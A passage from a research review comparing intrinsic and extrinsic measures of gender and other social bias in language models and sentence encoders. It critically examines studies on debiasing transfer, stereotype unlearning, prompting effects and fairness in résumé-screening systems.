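$$L = \ell + \alpha \sum_{w} \phi(w, x)^2$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary prediction loss and $\phi(w, x)$ is the change in the model's prediction when a group word $w$, such as "Muslim", is removed from the text $x$. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. A model trained in this way should not label "I am a Muslim" as hateful just because it names a religion. For gender, they trained a second classifier to guess the person's gender from the encoder's vector, and trained the encoder to make it fail.

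The table compares three ways of preparing a model for the second task. Lower is better in every row.

| Second task and measure | No first task | First task, no debiasing | First task with debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech on Gab, differences in false alarms between groups | 20.01 | 14.00 | 12.23 |
| Hate speech on Stormfront, same measure | 11.51 | 8.26 | 6.86 |
| Toxic tweets, % of false alarms for African American English | 21.23 | 21.02 | 18.76 |
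| Pronouns, gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences | 8.04 | 10.54 | 9.27 |

The model debiased on a first task did better than the model trained without that task in three of the four rows. But for hate speech, most of the improvement came from training on another hate speech dataset, with or without debiasing. On Gab, debiasing lowered the score by a further 1.77, which is less than the standard deviation of 3.3 across runs. Applying the penalty directly on Gab lowered the score much more, to about 4.

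The pronoun result is closest to STS-bias and NLI-bias because it concerns gender and occupations. The model was first trained to predict occupations from biographies. This made it more biased in pronoun resolution, and debiasing undid only about half of the increase, so skipping the biographies would have left less gender bias.

Debiasing transferred most clearly for African American English. Debiasing directly on the second task slightly increased false alarms for this dialect, whereas debiasing on the first task reduced them.

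Freezing the encoder to preserve the effect of debiasing gave mixed results. For tweets, it raised false alarms from 19% to 35%. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen encoder leaves too little flexibility for the new task layer, which then relies on simple but misleading clues.

They also looked at why debiasing sometimes lasts. In the debiased hate speech model, group words had little influence on predictions, and small changes to the weights barely altered that influence, so early training on a new task was unlikely to restore it. It is unclear whether the same holds for gender, because this method did not work for gender bias.

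### Unlearning stereotypes in larger models

*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* repeats the basic experiment with three newer language models: Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Phi-3. The researchers asked questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" and compared the probabilities of "women" and "men". They trained the models to give the stereotyped answer less often and the opposite answer more often, with a penalty on the squared difference between the two probabilities. Without this penalty, Gemma overcorrected, and the probability of the stereotyped answer fell from 0.81 to 0.

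They then fine-tuned each model to make predictions about people from census and credit records. The table shows the results for predicting who earns more than $50,000. The last two columns give the difference between men and women in how often the model predicted a high income.

| Model | Probability gap before unlearning | After | Income prediction gap before unlearning | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
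| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.560 | 0.059 | 0.308 | 0.303 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.614 | 0.092 | 0.313 | 0.303 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.418 | 0.029 | 0.342 | 0.331 |

The intrinsic gap shrank by 85% to 93%, but the gap in predictions shrank by only 2% to 3%. Fairness improved in 23 of 27 comparisons across three datasets and three fairness measures. Three of the four exceptions were on the German Credit dataset, where two of Llama's three measures roughly doubled.

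Unlearning a stereotype should have only a small effect on income prediction, because it doesn't change the labels the model learns from. More men than women in the records earn over $50,000, so even a perfect classifier would show a gap.

Unlearning sometimes reduced bias much more when combined with changes to the task data. In one test, the researchers kept Llama frozen and trained a simple classifier on its vectors to predict employment. The gap between women and men was 0.084 with neither method, 0.071 after unlearning alone, 0.080 after only adding gender-swapped records, and 0.014 after both.

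The researchers used LoRA when they did fine-tune the models. LoRA trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Kaneko and colleagues updated the whole encoder, which gives fine-tuning more opportunity to undo the debiasing. The two results may therefore be compatible.

### Prompting with matched measures

*Bias after Prompting* tests whether a model's biases stay the same when it answers a prompt. Its main test uses 3,160 WinoBias sentences, each with two occupations and a pronoun. An occupation's bias score is the difference between how often the model links it to male pronouns and how often to female ones. If a model linked the mechanic to the pronoun in 80% of the sentences with "he" and 30% of those with "she", the mechanic's score would be 50 points.

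The intrinsic version of this score is based on the model's probabilities when it continues a text, and the extrinsic version on a multiple-choice question about the same sentence. Within each of four models, the correlation between the two sets of occupation scores was at least 0.94. The correlation was also high when the model reasoned step by step before answering.

These correlations are much stronger than those for fine-tuned masked language models, partly because the two measures are almost the same test. They use the same sentences, occupations and scoring formula, and the model's weights don't change between them. The result shows that a model's stereotypes persist when the format changes, but not that SEAT or StereoSet scores would predict how a prompted model behaves.

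The amount of bias can also change even when the correlation across occupations is high. The table gives the average size of the occupation scores, in percentage points.

| Model | Intrinsic | Prompt without examples | Prompt with three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9 | 27.8 | 25.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0 | 9.9 | 11.2 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5 | 28.2 | 27.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.1 | Not reliable | 29.2 |

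Prompting roughly halved the bias of Llama 3 70B but hardly changed that of Falcon. The published results for Mistral without examples are identical to those for Llama 3 8B in all eight columns, which must be a copying error.

A developer choosing between these models would need to know how they rank by bias. Llama 3 8B is the most biased of the four by the intrinsic score but third when prompted with examples. The two rankings agree on four of the six pairs of models, which gives a Kendall's τ of 0.33. Four models are too few to establish how well the intrinsic score predicts the ranking, but the correlations of 0.94 and above do not show this either.

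The correlations varied more for other groups. In a question-answering test, they were at least 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality. Training models to follow instructions made little difference to their gender associations. For Mistral and Falcon, the intrinsic scores before and after this training correlated at 0.98 or more, and the average bias fell by less than 7 points.

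### Can a prompt remove the bias?

Prompting can't change a model's weights, so the researchers tried to reduce bias by rewording the prompt. Asking Llama 3 8B to explain possible stereotypes, or to reconsider its answer, slightly increased its average bias, from 27.8 to between 29 and 30. Replacing the occupations with neutral placeholders in a first question lowered it to 5.7. The same method did much less to weaken the pattern of stereotypes in the other models, where the correlation with the intrinsic scores remained at 0.88 or higher.

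Telling Llama 3 8B the opposite of each stereotype, for example that most flutists are men and most drummers are women, lowered its average bias to 9.3. The correlation with the intrinsic scores became −0.47, so the prompt had partly reversed the stereotypes instead of removing them. An irrelevant statement, such as "all people are alive", had almost no effect, which is good evidence that the prompt's content mattered and not just the added text.

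Examples in the prompt had a weaker effect. With 100 anti-stereotypical examples, chosen to focus on the occupations with the most bias, the score fell to 15.1. The biases became smaller but kept much the same pattern, so the correlation was still 0.91. Stereotypical examples raised the score to about 30.

### Large language models on entailment items

*Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* includes entailment items about men whose occupations are stereotyped as male or female. Each label was correct for a third of the items. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, gave the following answers.

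| Occupation in the premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped as male | 58.9% | 6.3% | 34.8% |
| Stereotyped as female | 36.0% | 6.3% | 57.7% |

The model chose neutral for 6.3% of the items, so it must have been wrong on at least 81% of those where neutral was correct. This low rate is not by itself evidence of a gender stereotype, since it is the same for both kinds of occupation. The stereotype appears in the other two columns, where 22.9% of the answers shifted from entailment to contradiction when the occupation changed from male to female, as if the model treated the person in the premise as a woman.

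Some of that shift may be legitimate, because at least one premise about a nanny contains the pronoun "she". High word overlap between premise and hypothesis also makes neutral answers less likely. On ordinary MNLI pairs with more than 80% overlap, GPT-5.1 answered neutral 21.4% of the time. That is still more than three times as often as on the occupation items, so overlap alone probably doesn't explain the low rate of neutral answers on those items.

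The same paper combines a male-typed occupation with four cues unrelated to social groups, such as a hypothesis much shorter than its premise. All five cues favor entailment. GPT-5.1 got 55.8% of these items right without extended reasoning and 57.1% with it. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy rose from 61.1% to 63.4%. Most errors were on items whose correct answer was neutral or contradiction.

These scores are weak evidence about gender bias, partly because of the other four cues and partly because of how the neutral items are worded. In those items, the premise describes a person with a name such as Alex, and the hypothesis begins with "He". The official answer is neutral because Alex could be a woman. But many readers would assume that "He" refers to Alex and choose entailment, whatever Alex's job. The test has no matching items with "She", which would show whether the occupation makes a difference.

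### Associations and decisions

Prompted models show stereotypes most clearly when the text doesn't determine the answer. *Bias after Prompting* tests models on WinoBias sentences, half of which are ambiguous because the pronoun could refer to either occupation. When prompted without examples, Llama 3 8B had an average bias of 48.7 points on the ambiguous sentences and 7.3 on those with a clear answer. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 17.1 and 2.7.

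This may explain why Abdullah X found that strong associations between Chilean surnames and social status did not reliably predict decisions. Each of the 192 invented applicants came with four kinds of relevant evidence, and the main test specified how the models should weigh it. Leaving out the weights did not give elite surnames a reliable advantage either.

Abdullah X compared the eight models with one another and also compared individual pairs of elite and common surnames within them. The correlation between association and decision was 0.07 over 80 combinations of surname pair and model. But the effects on decisions were mostly close to zero, so there was little real variation for any association score to predict.

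Models also differed in whether they would act on an association. When forced to guess, GPT-5.4 Mini put the probability of a high-status school or university 41 points higher for elite surnames than for common ones. When allowed to answer that a surname was not enough to judge by, it did so every time. Gemini 3.6 Flash, given the same option, still inferred status from every elite surname. Neither model clearly favoured elite applicants in its decisions.

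One model, Qwen 3.7 Max, did react to surnames, but not to their status. It scored the same applicants lower when a surname was visible than when it was not, by 2.7 points for elite surnames, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones. An intrinsic test that compared only elite and common surnames could not predict this drop.

Abdullah X had planned to repeat the test with new runs and with English prompts, but cancelled these checks because spending had reached $7.10, above the preset limit of $6.75. The results therefore apply only to one set of prompts and to applicants with complete records. An association could influence a decision more if important evidence were missing.

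## How close are these tests to real uses and real harms?

Intrinsic and extrinsic measures are nearly the same for recruitment software that ranks applicants by the cosine similarity between their CVs and a job advertisement. They differ more for software that adds a trained task layer. How much we can learn about a product from STS-bias or NLI-bias therefore depends on how the product uses its encoder. It also depends on whether the test's ideal behaviour is right for the product.

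### When STS-bias is a WEAT score

Let $n$, $f$ and $m$ be an encoder's vectors for "A nurse is walking", "A woman is walking" and "A man is walking". If the software computes similarity as a cosine, the STS-bias difference for this occupation and template is

$$\cos(n, f) - \cos(n, m) = s(n, \{f\}, \{m\})$$

The right-hand side is WEAT's association score $s(w,A,B)$ when $A$ and $B$ each contain one item. If the two cosines are 0.82 and 0.77, both tests give 0.05. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls the STS-bias difference a "similarity delta" and states that it should average zero if a model has learned no link between the occupation and gender.

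STS-bias matches a WEAT score exactly only within a single template. It compares a sentence about a nurse walking with sentences about a woman walking and a man walking, then averages over templates. A WEAT score whose sets included all the templates would also compare the nurse walking with a woman flying a plane.

When all vectors have length 1, the difference equals $n \cdot (f - m)$, which depends on how far the nurse's vector extends in the direction from the man's sentence to the woman's. If a developer removes that direction from every vector, $f$ and $m$ become identical, so the difference is 0 for every occupation. The encoder would then pass the test on this template even if a task layer could still use gender information in other directions.

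The equivalence no longer holds when a fine-tuned layer scores similarity. BERT normally encodes both sentences of a pair together, so it produces no separate vector for the nurse's sentence. The trained layer can also give gender more or less weight than a cosine would. The same encoder can therefore have one STS-bias score with cosine similarity and another with the trained layer.

Some researchers instead classify a measure as intrinsic or extrinsic by whether the model has been fine-tuned, as Lum and colleagues note in a 2024 version of their paper. By that definition, even BBQ, a popular set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, is an intrinsic measure if a model answers the questions before fine-tuning.

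### Should the two ratings be equal?

Under the rules of the task, the ideal answer in NLI-bias is neutral, because a person's occupation doesn't establish their gender. Felkner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to harmful claims about LGBTQ+ people, because a person's identity gives no reason to believe or reject such claims. But they note that MNLI contains equal shares of all three labels, while the right answer in their test is always neutral, and that this mismatch may lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to bias.

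No such rule requires equal similarity ratings. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) gives US figures in which women make up 76.5% of human resources workers and 15.4% of engineers in a broad "miscellaneous" category. If similarity means the chance that two sentences describe the same event, a sentence about a human resources worker should be closer to one about a woman than to one about a man. A model whose gaps followed the labour statistics exactly would be perfectly accurate in this sense, but it would get an $r$ of 1 on the original STS-bias score, the worst possible result.

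Requiring "man" and "woman" to score equally for every occupation may also be too strict, because the two words differ in frequency and in their other uses. An encoder could place all sentences slightly closer to one of the words without linking any job to a gender.

One argument for equality is that an encoder's associations reflect stereotypes as well as statistics. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) compared the gender associations of occupations in word vectors with official British employment figures and found a correlation of 0.57. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) found a rank correlation of 0.51 between similar associations and crowd workers' judgements of which jobs are stereotyped. Stereotypes and employment overlap, so these correlations don't show how much of an association is accurate.

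Anyone who wants a model to match reality has to choose which data represent it. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) combines US employment figures for 106 occupations with people's ratings, from 1 to 7, of how male each job seems. It converts a rating $R$ to a percentage with $(R - 1)/6 \times 100$, so a rating of 5.5 becomes 75%. The employment figures put writers and authors in one category, while the ratings separate them. Using equality as the target avoids these choices, and the target doesn't need revising when the workforce changes.

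The best argument for equality concerns decisions about individuals. If a man's CV shows that he works in human resources, the national share of men in that field adds nothing about his suitability. If the software still places him further from a human resources job because he is a man, it misjudges him by applying a generalisation that is accurate only for the workforce as a whole. This argument is strong for recruitment but much weaker for software that has to infer what a vague sentence probably describes.

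Wilson and Caliskan also question equality as a goal, pointing out that common debiasing methods assume groups should ideally be the same. They cite Drage and Mackereth, who argued in 2022 that fair hiring requires attention to the power imbalances behind the tools. For example, if an advertisement asks for experience in jobs that past discrimination kept some women out of, equal ratings would not help those women.

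### Trick tests and longer tasks

Lum and colleagues call standard bias benchmarks "trick tests" because they use contrived scenarios without context to provoke a link between a model's output and a social group. In BBQ, for example, a model may have to guess whether a girl or a boy is better at mathematics, which few users would ask it to do. The criticism also applies to STS-bias and NLI-bias, since hardly anyone needs software to decide whether a nurse eating a bagel implies a woman eating a bagel.

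They propose RUTEd evaluations instead (pronounced "rooted", for Realistic Use and Tangible Effects). To see whether a short test predicts behaviour in longer tasks, they measured how likely a male or a female word was to follow a phrase such as "accountant is", for 40 occupations. They then had models write bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do each job, descriptions of imaginary product users (personas), and paragraphs for people learning English. Each model wrote 30 or 64 texts per occupation and task. The researchers classed each text as male or female according to the majority of its pronouns.

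They used three scores. Here $p^m_o$ and $p^f_o$ are the shares of male and female results for occupation $o$, $p^s_o$ and $p^a_o$ are the shares that fit and contradict the stereotype, and $O$ is the number of occupations.

| Score | Formula | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | $\frac{1}{O}\sum_o \lvert p^m_o - p^f_o \rvert$ | Any departure from equal shares |
| Skew | $\frac{1}{O}\sum_o (p^m_o - p^f_o)$ | More men across all jobs |
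| Stereotype | $\frac{1}{O}\sum_o (p^s_o - p^a_o)$ | More people in jobs typical of their gender |

The rank correlations between the short test and each task were:

| Task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Paragraphs for learners | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average rank correlation is 0.12. Lum and colleagues conclude that nothing yet justifies using standard benchmarks as proxies for bias in real use. That is fair if the burden of proof is on those who use the benchmarks this way, but the experiment can't rule out a moderate correlation. Only seven models had results for both kinds of test, and a rank correlation over seven models must reach about 0.79 to be significant. The seven models also came from only two families, with three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM.

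The researchers also checked how often the short test picked out the least biased of the seven models. It failed in all nine attempts, but there is about a one-in-four chance that nine random choices would all miss too. Their definition of "least biased" is also odd, because for skew they chose the lowest value even when it was negative. A model that wrote only about women would therefore count as the least biased.

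Results on one longer task barely predicted results on another either. Averaged over the three scores, the rank correlations were 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and paragraphs, and 0.18 between personas and paragraphs. If this holds for more models, no single test can predict bias in all three tasks.

Lum and colleagues say that even extrinsic measures fail to predict bias in more realistic use. Their experiment does not test this directly, because the short test uses next-word probabilities, which many researchers would class as intrinsic. The experiment also left out STS-bias, NLI-bias and sentence encoders. The researchers acknowledge that they neither validated the three tasks as realistic nor measured effects on people.

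Equal shares suit some of these tasks better than others. A parent may want stories in which girls and boys are equally likely to become engineers, but a designer may want personas that resemble the product's actual users.

### Comparing models before their use is known

A developer with several candidate encoders usually can't build the finished product with each of them. Felkner and colleagues therefore argue for "midstream" tests, which compare many models on a recognisable language task without requiring knowledge of the final use. They propose entailment as such a task. STS-bias with a fine-tuned layer would also qualify as a midstream test.

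Even if the test sentences are artificial, a test can be useful as long as models that do badly on it also do badly in the product. But nobody has shown this for either test, and the low correlations between Lum and colleagues' tasks make it doubtful that one midstream test could work for every product. Felkner and colleagues' entailment scores also disagreed with one another, depending on how they treated contradiction.

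Midstream testing also takes a lot of computing. For the first version of their paper, Felkner and colleagues used about 1,200 hours of GPU time on nine models in three versions each. They recommend combining midstream tests with tests of the pretrained model and the finished system.

### Occupations and gender in commercial embedding models

Many companies buy access to an embedding model, a sentence encoder that supplies vectors for search and matching. In *Bias in Text Embedding Models* (2024), Rakivnenko, Maslej and colleagues compared nine models, including products from OpenAI, Amazon, Cohere and Voyage AI. For nearly 60 occupations, they measured whether each model associated the job more with "woman" than "man", and more with "girl" than "boy".

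The differences ranged from about −0.02 to 0.02 for Voyage AI's model and from about −0.2 to 0.5 for msmarco-distilbert-cos-v5, a search model from the Technical University of Darmstadt. Most models placed nurses closer to the female words, but OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 also placed CEOs closer to the female words. Cohere's model placed lawyers closer to "girl" than "boy" but closer to "man" than "woman".

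Rakivnenko and colleagues conclude that some models are far more biased than others. The ranges alone don't establish this, because some models' scores are more spread out than others'. A difference of 0.02 can reorder many search results if most documents score between 0.70 and 0.75, but few if the scores are spread from 0 to 1. As with STS-bias ratings, dividing each range by the standard deviation of the model's ordinary scores would make the comparison fairer.

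Some results look more like quirks than stereotypes. Llama 2 70B placed every occupation, including construction worker, closer to the female words. The model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence associated "sheriff" strongly with women, but the version tested was made for Chinese, and the test words were English.

Despite its commercial setting, this study is almost purely intrinsic. It doesn't give a formula for its scores, but if they are differences between cosine similarities, each is a WEAT association score for a single word. The researchers note that bias may take other forms once a business uses a model.

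### An audit of encoders for job recommendation

In the 2026 audit of recruitment encoders, Yadav asked whether fine-tuning an encoder for recruitment makes it more biased. One fine-tuning method, binary classification, trains the encoder to tell relevant pairs of documents from irrelevant ones. The other, knowledge distillation, trains it to reproduce a teacher model's output. The table compares both with the encoder E5-Base. A higher cosine between the biographies of men and women in the same profession counts as less bias. The StereoSet columns give the average cosine with the stereotypical option minus the average with the anti-stereotypical one, so a positive value indicates a stereotype. An asterisk marks a significant difference from zero.

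| Encoder | Biographies | StereoSet, profession | StereoSet, gender | StereoSet, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5-Base | 0.776 | 0.0018 | −0.0017 | 0.0094* |
| After binary classification | 0.764 | −0.0002 | 0.0142 | 0.0135 |
| After distillation | 0.599 | 0.0129* | 0.0132* | −0.0004 |

Yadav concludes that distillation increases bias and that binary classification has no detectable effect. The evidence for this from the biographies depends on how the vectors are processed. The score fell in all 28 professions, but when Yadav subtracted the average vector from all the vectors, the difference became unstable and sometimes changed sign.

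The formula helps explain why. For vectors of length 1, the average cosine between all the men and all the women in a profession equals the dot product of their average vectors, $\bar{m} \cdot \bar{f}$. The more the biographies differ, the shorter these averages become. Even when gender makes no difference and both averages point in exactly the same direction, the score drops from 0.77 to 0.60 if their lengths fall from 0.88 to 0.775. Distillation may therefore have lowered the score just by spreading the vectors out.

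The StereoSet results are less sensitive to this problem, but they are mixed. Distillation raised the score for professions and removed the one for race. The gender score after distillation was significant, but it was slightly lower than the non-significant score after binary classification, so the gender results are no evidence that distillation is worse.

Yadav says that the audit measures vectors, not the ranking of any applicant. The audit is an intrinsic study of text that resembles what recruitment software reads. An extrinsic study would have to check whether equally qualified women and men appear at different positions in search results.

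### Rankings of applicants

Wilson and Caliskan ran a test of this kind two years earlier, using cosines to choose applicants. They collected 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations and made copies of each résumé with different names. For each job description, they used each of three embedding models to select the 10% of résumés with the highest cosines. Across the 27 combinations of model and occupation, male names were selected significantly more often in 51.9% and female names in 11.1%.

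These preferences did not match the gender balance of the workforce. Female names had an advantage for some engineering jobs, where few workers are women, but not for human resources jobs, where most are. Wilson and Caliskan suggest that the models treat men as the default, a preference that the original STS-bias score would largely miss.

The size and direction of the gender effect are less certain than the percentages make them look. The significance tests count copies of the same résumé under different names as separate observations, so 20 schoolteacher résumés with 80 names each became 1,600 observations. The results within each race also fit poorly with the overall preference for men. Women had an advantage slightly more often than men among white names (25.9% of comparisons against 18.5%) and much more often among Black names (66.7% against 14.8%).

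Reducing each résumé to a name and a job title raised the share of comparisons with a significant gender difference from 63% to 85.2%. All of the increase came from advantages for female names. This is a reason for caution with STS-bias, whose sentences are about as short as the shortened résumés.

A trained scoring system is further from the encoder's geometry. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, built one for each of nine encoders, using 24,000 synthetic applicants. They deliberately trained the systems on scores biased by gender, as past hiring decisions may be, and kept a set of fair scores for evaluation. They also ran the experiment on "scrubbed" biographies, without names, pronouns or titles. The table shows results for three encoders. The first two columns show how often a separate classifier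 guessed the applicant's gender correctly, and the others show what share of the top 100 applicants by fair score were also in the system's top 100.

| Encoder | Gender guessed, original | Gender guessed, scrubbed | Best men and women found, original | Best men and women found, scrubbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 97.6% | 75.7% | 98.0%, 35.3% | 81.6%, 60.8% |
| BERT Base | 99.0% | 77.4% | 91.8%, 39.2% | 81.6%, 66.7% |
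| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 99.5% | 80.2% | 95.9%, 47.0% | 85.7%, 70.6% |

With the original biographies, the GloVe system found 48 of the 49 best men but only 18 of the 51 best women. An error like this would deny real applicants an interview, which is clearly unfair, whereas a gap between two similarity ratings needs further argument to count as unfair.

Scrubbing the biographies affected the gap between men and women much more than the choice of encoder did. Across the nine encoders, the gap was 49 to 63 percentage points with the original biographies and 9 to 21 points after scrubbing. Training the systems to suppress gender information narrowed the gap for every encoder with the original biographies, but for only five of the nine after scrubbing.

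How easily a classifier could guess gender did not predict the gap. The rank correlation between the two across the nine encoders, calculated from the published figures, is about −0.3 both with and without scrubbing. This is weak evidence because there are only nine encoders and the researchers tuned each system partly for equal treatment. The bias also came from the training scores, so the experiment shows how well an encoder passes on a bias, not whether it contains stereotypes of its own.

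*ConFit v2* (2025) found a similar effect when matching résumés with jobs. Among the résumés in its training data where the applicant's gender was known, 72% came from men. Adding gender information to that data widened the gender gap in the rankings by about 10%.

Bias in hiring software can also go against the usual stereotype. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) had 13 chat models screen résumés. Only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, by 1.92 percentage points. Ten models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no clear preference. A developer who tested a chat model only for associations between men and prestigious jobs might wrongly expect it to favour men.

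### Groups, languages and jobs outside the tests

Most STS-bias and NLI-bias experiments compare only women and men, and Yadav's audit has the same limit because of its datasets. The most direct extension of STS-bias is Jain and colleagues' version, which covers seven identities. For entailment, Felkner and colleagues cover nine LGBTQ+ groups, but their test is limited to English and the United States, and the survey it is based on included too few Black, Hispanic, Native American and older people.

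Comparing the words "man" and "woman" also hides differences within each gender. In Wilson and Caliskan's experiment, résumés with white men's names had an advantage over those with Black men's names in all 27 comparisons. This result needs some caution too, because in a parallel experiment with white and Black names that were equally common in a large body of text, Black names had the advantage more often than white ones.

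Languages with grammatical gender need a different test, because many occupations have two forms. The Spanish word "enfermera" means a female nurse, so its closeness to "woman" is part of its meaning. *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (2019) adapts WEAT by comparing how strongly masculine job titles lean male with how strongly feminine titles lean female. STS-bias could do the same by checking whether a sentence about an "enfermera" is closer to one about a woman than a sentence about an "enfermero" is to one about a man.

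Santhosh, Govind and colleagues (2025), in *IndiCASA*, extend the range of groups to caste, religion, disability and socioeconomic status in India, with 2,575 human-checked sentences. They train an encoder to separate stereotypical sentences from anti-stereotypical ones, then use it to measure bias in what language models write. The encoder has to place a sentence about a Brahmin family in a mansion far from one about a Dalit family in a mansion, because only the first fits the stereotype. An encoder that treated the two sentences as equal, which is the ideal result on STS-bias, would be useless for this purpose.

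Tests built on lists of occupations miss bias among people who do the same job. Lum and colleagues note that a model might associate men with the best performers in an occupation and women with the worst. Men and women may also describe the same work differently. Wilson and Caliskan cite a 2022 study in which women's résumés more often contained words such as "cared" and "volunteered", while men's more often contained "repaired" and "competed", and these differences correlated with hiring outcomes. Such differences in wording may explain why classifiers could still guess gender from about three-quarters of the scrubbed biographies, but the STS-bias and NLI-bias sentences don't include them.
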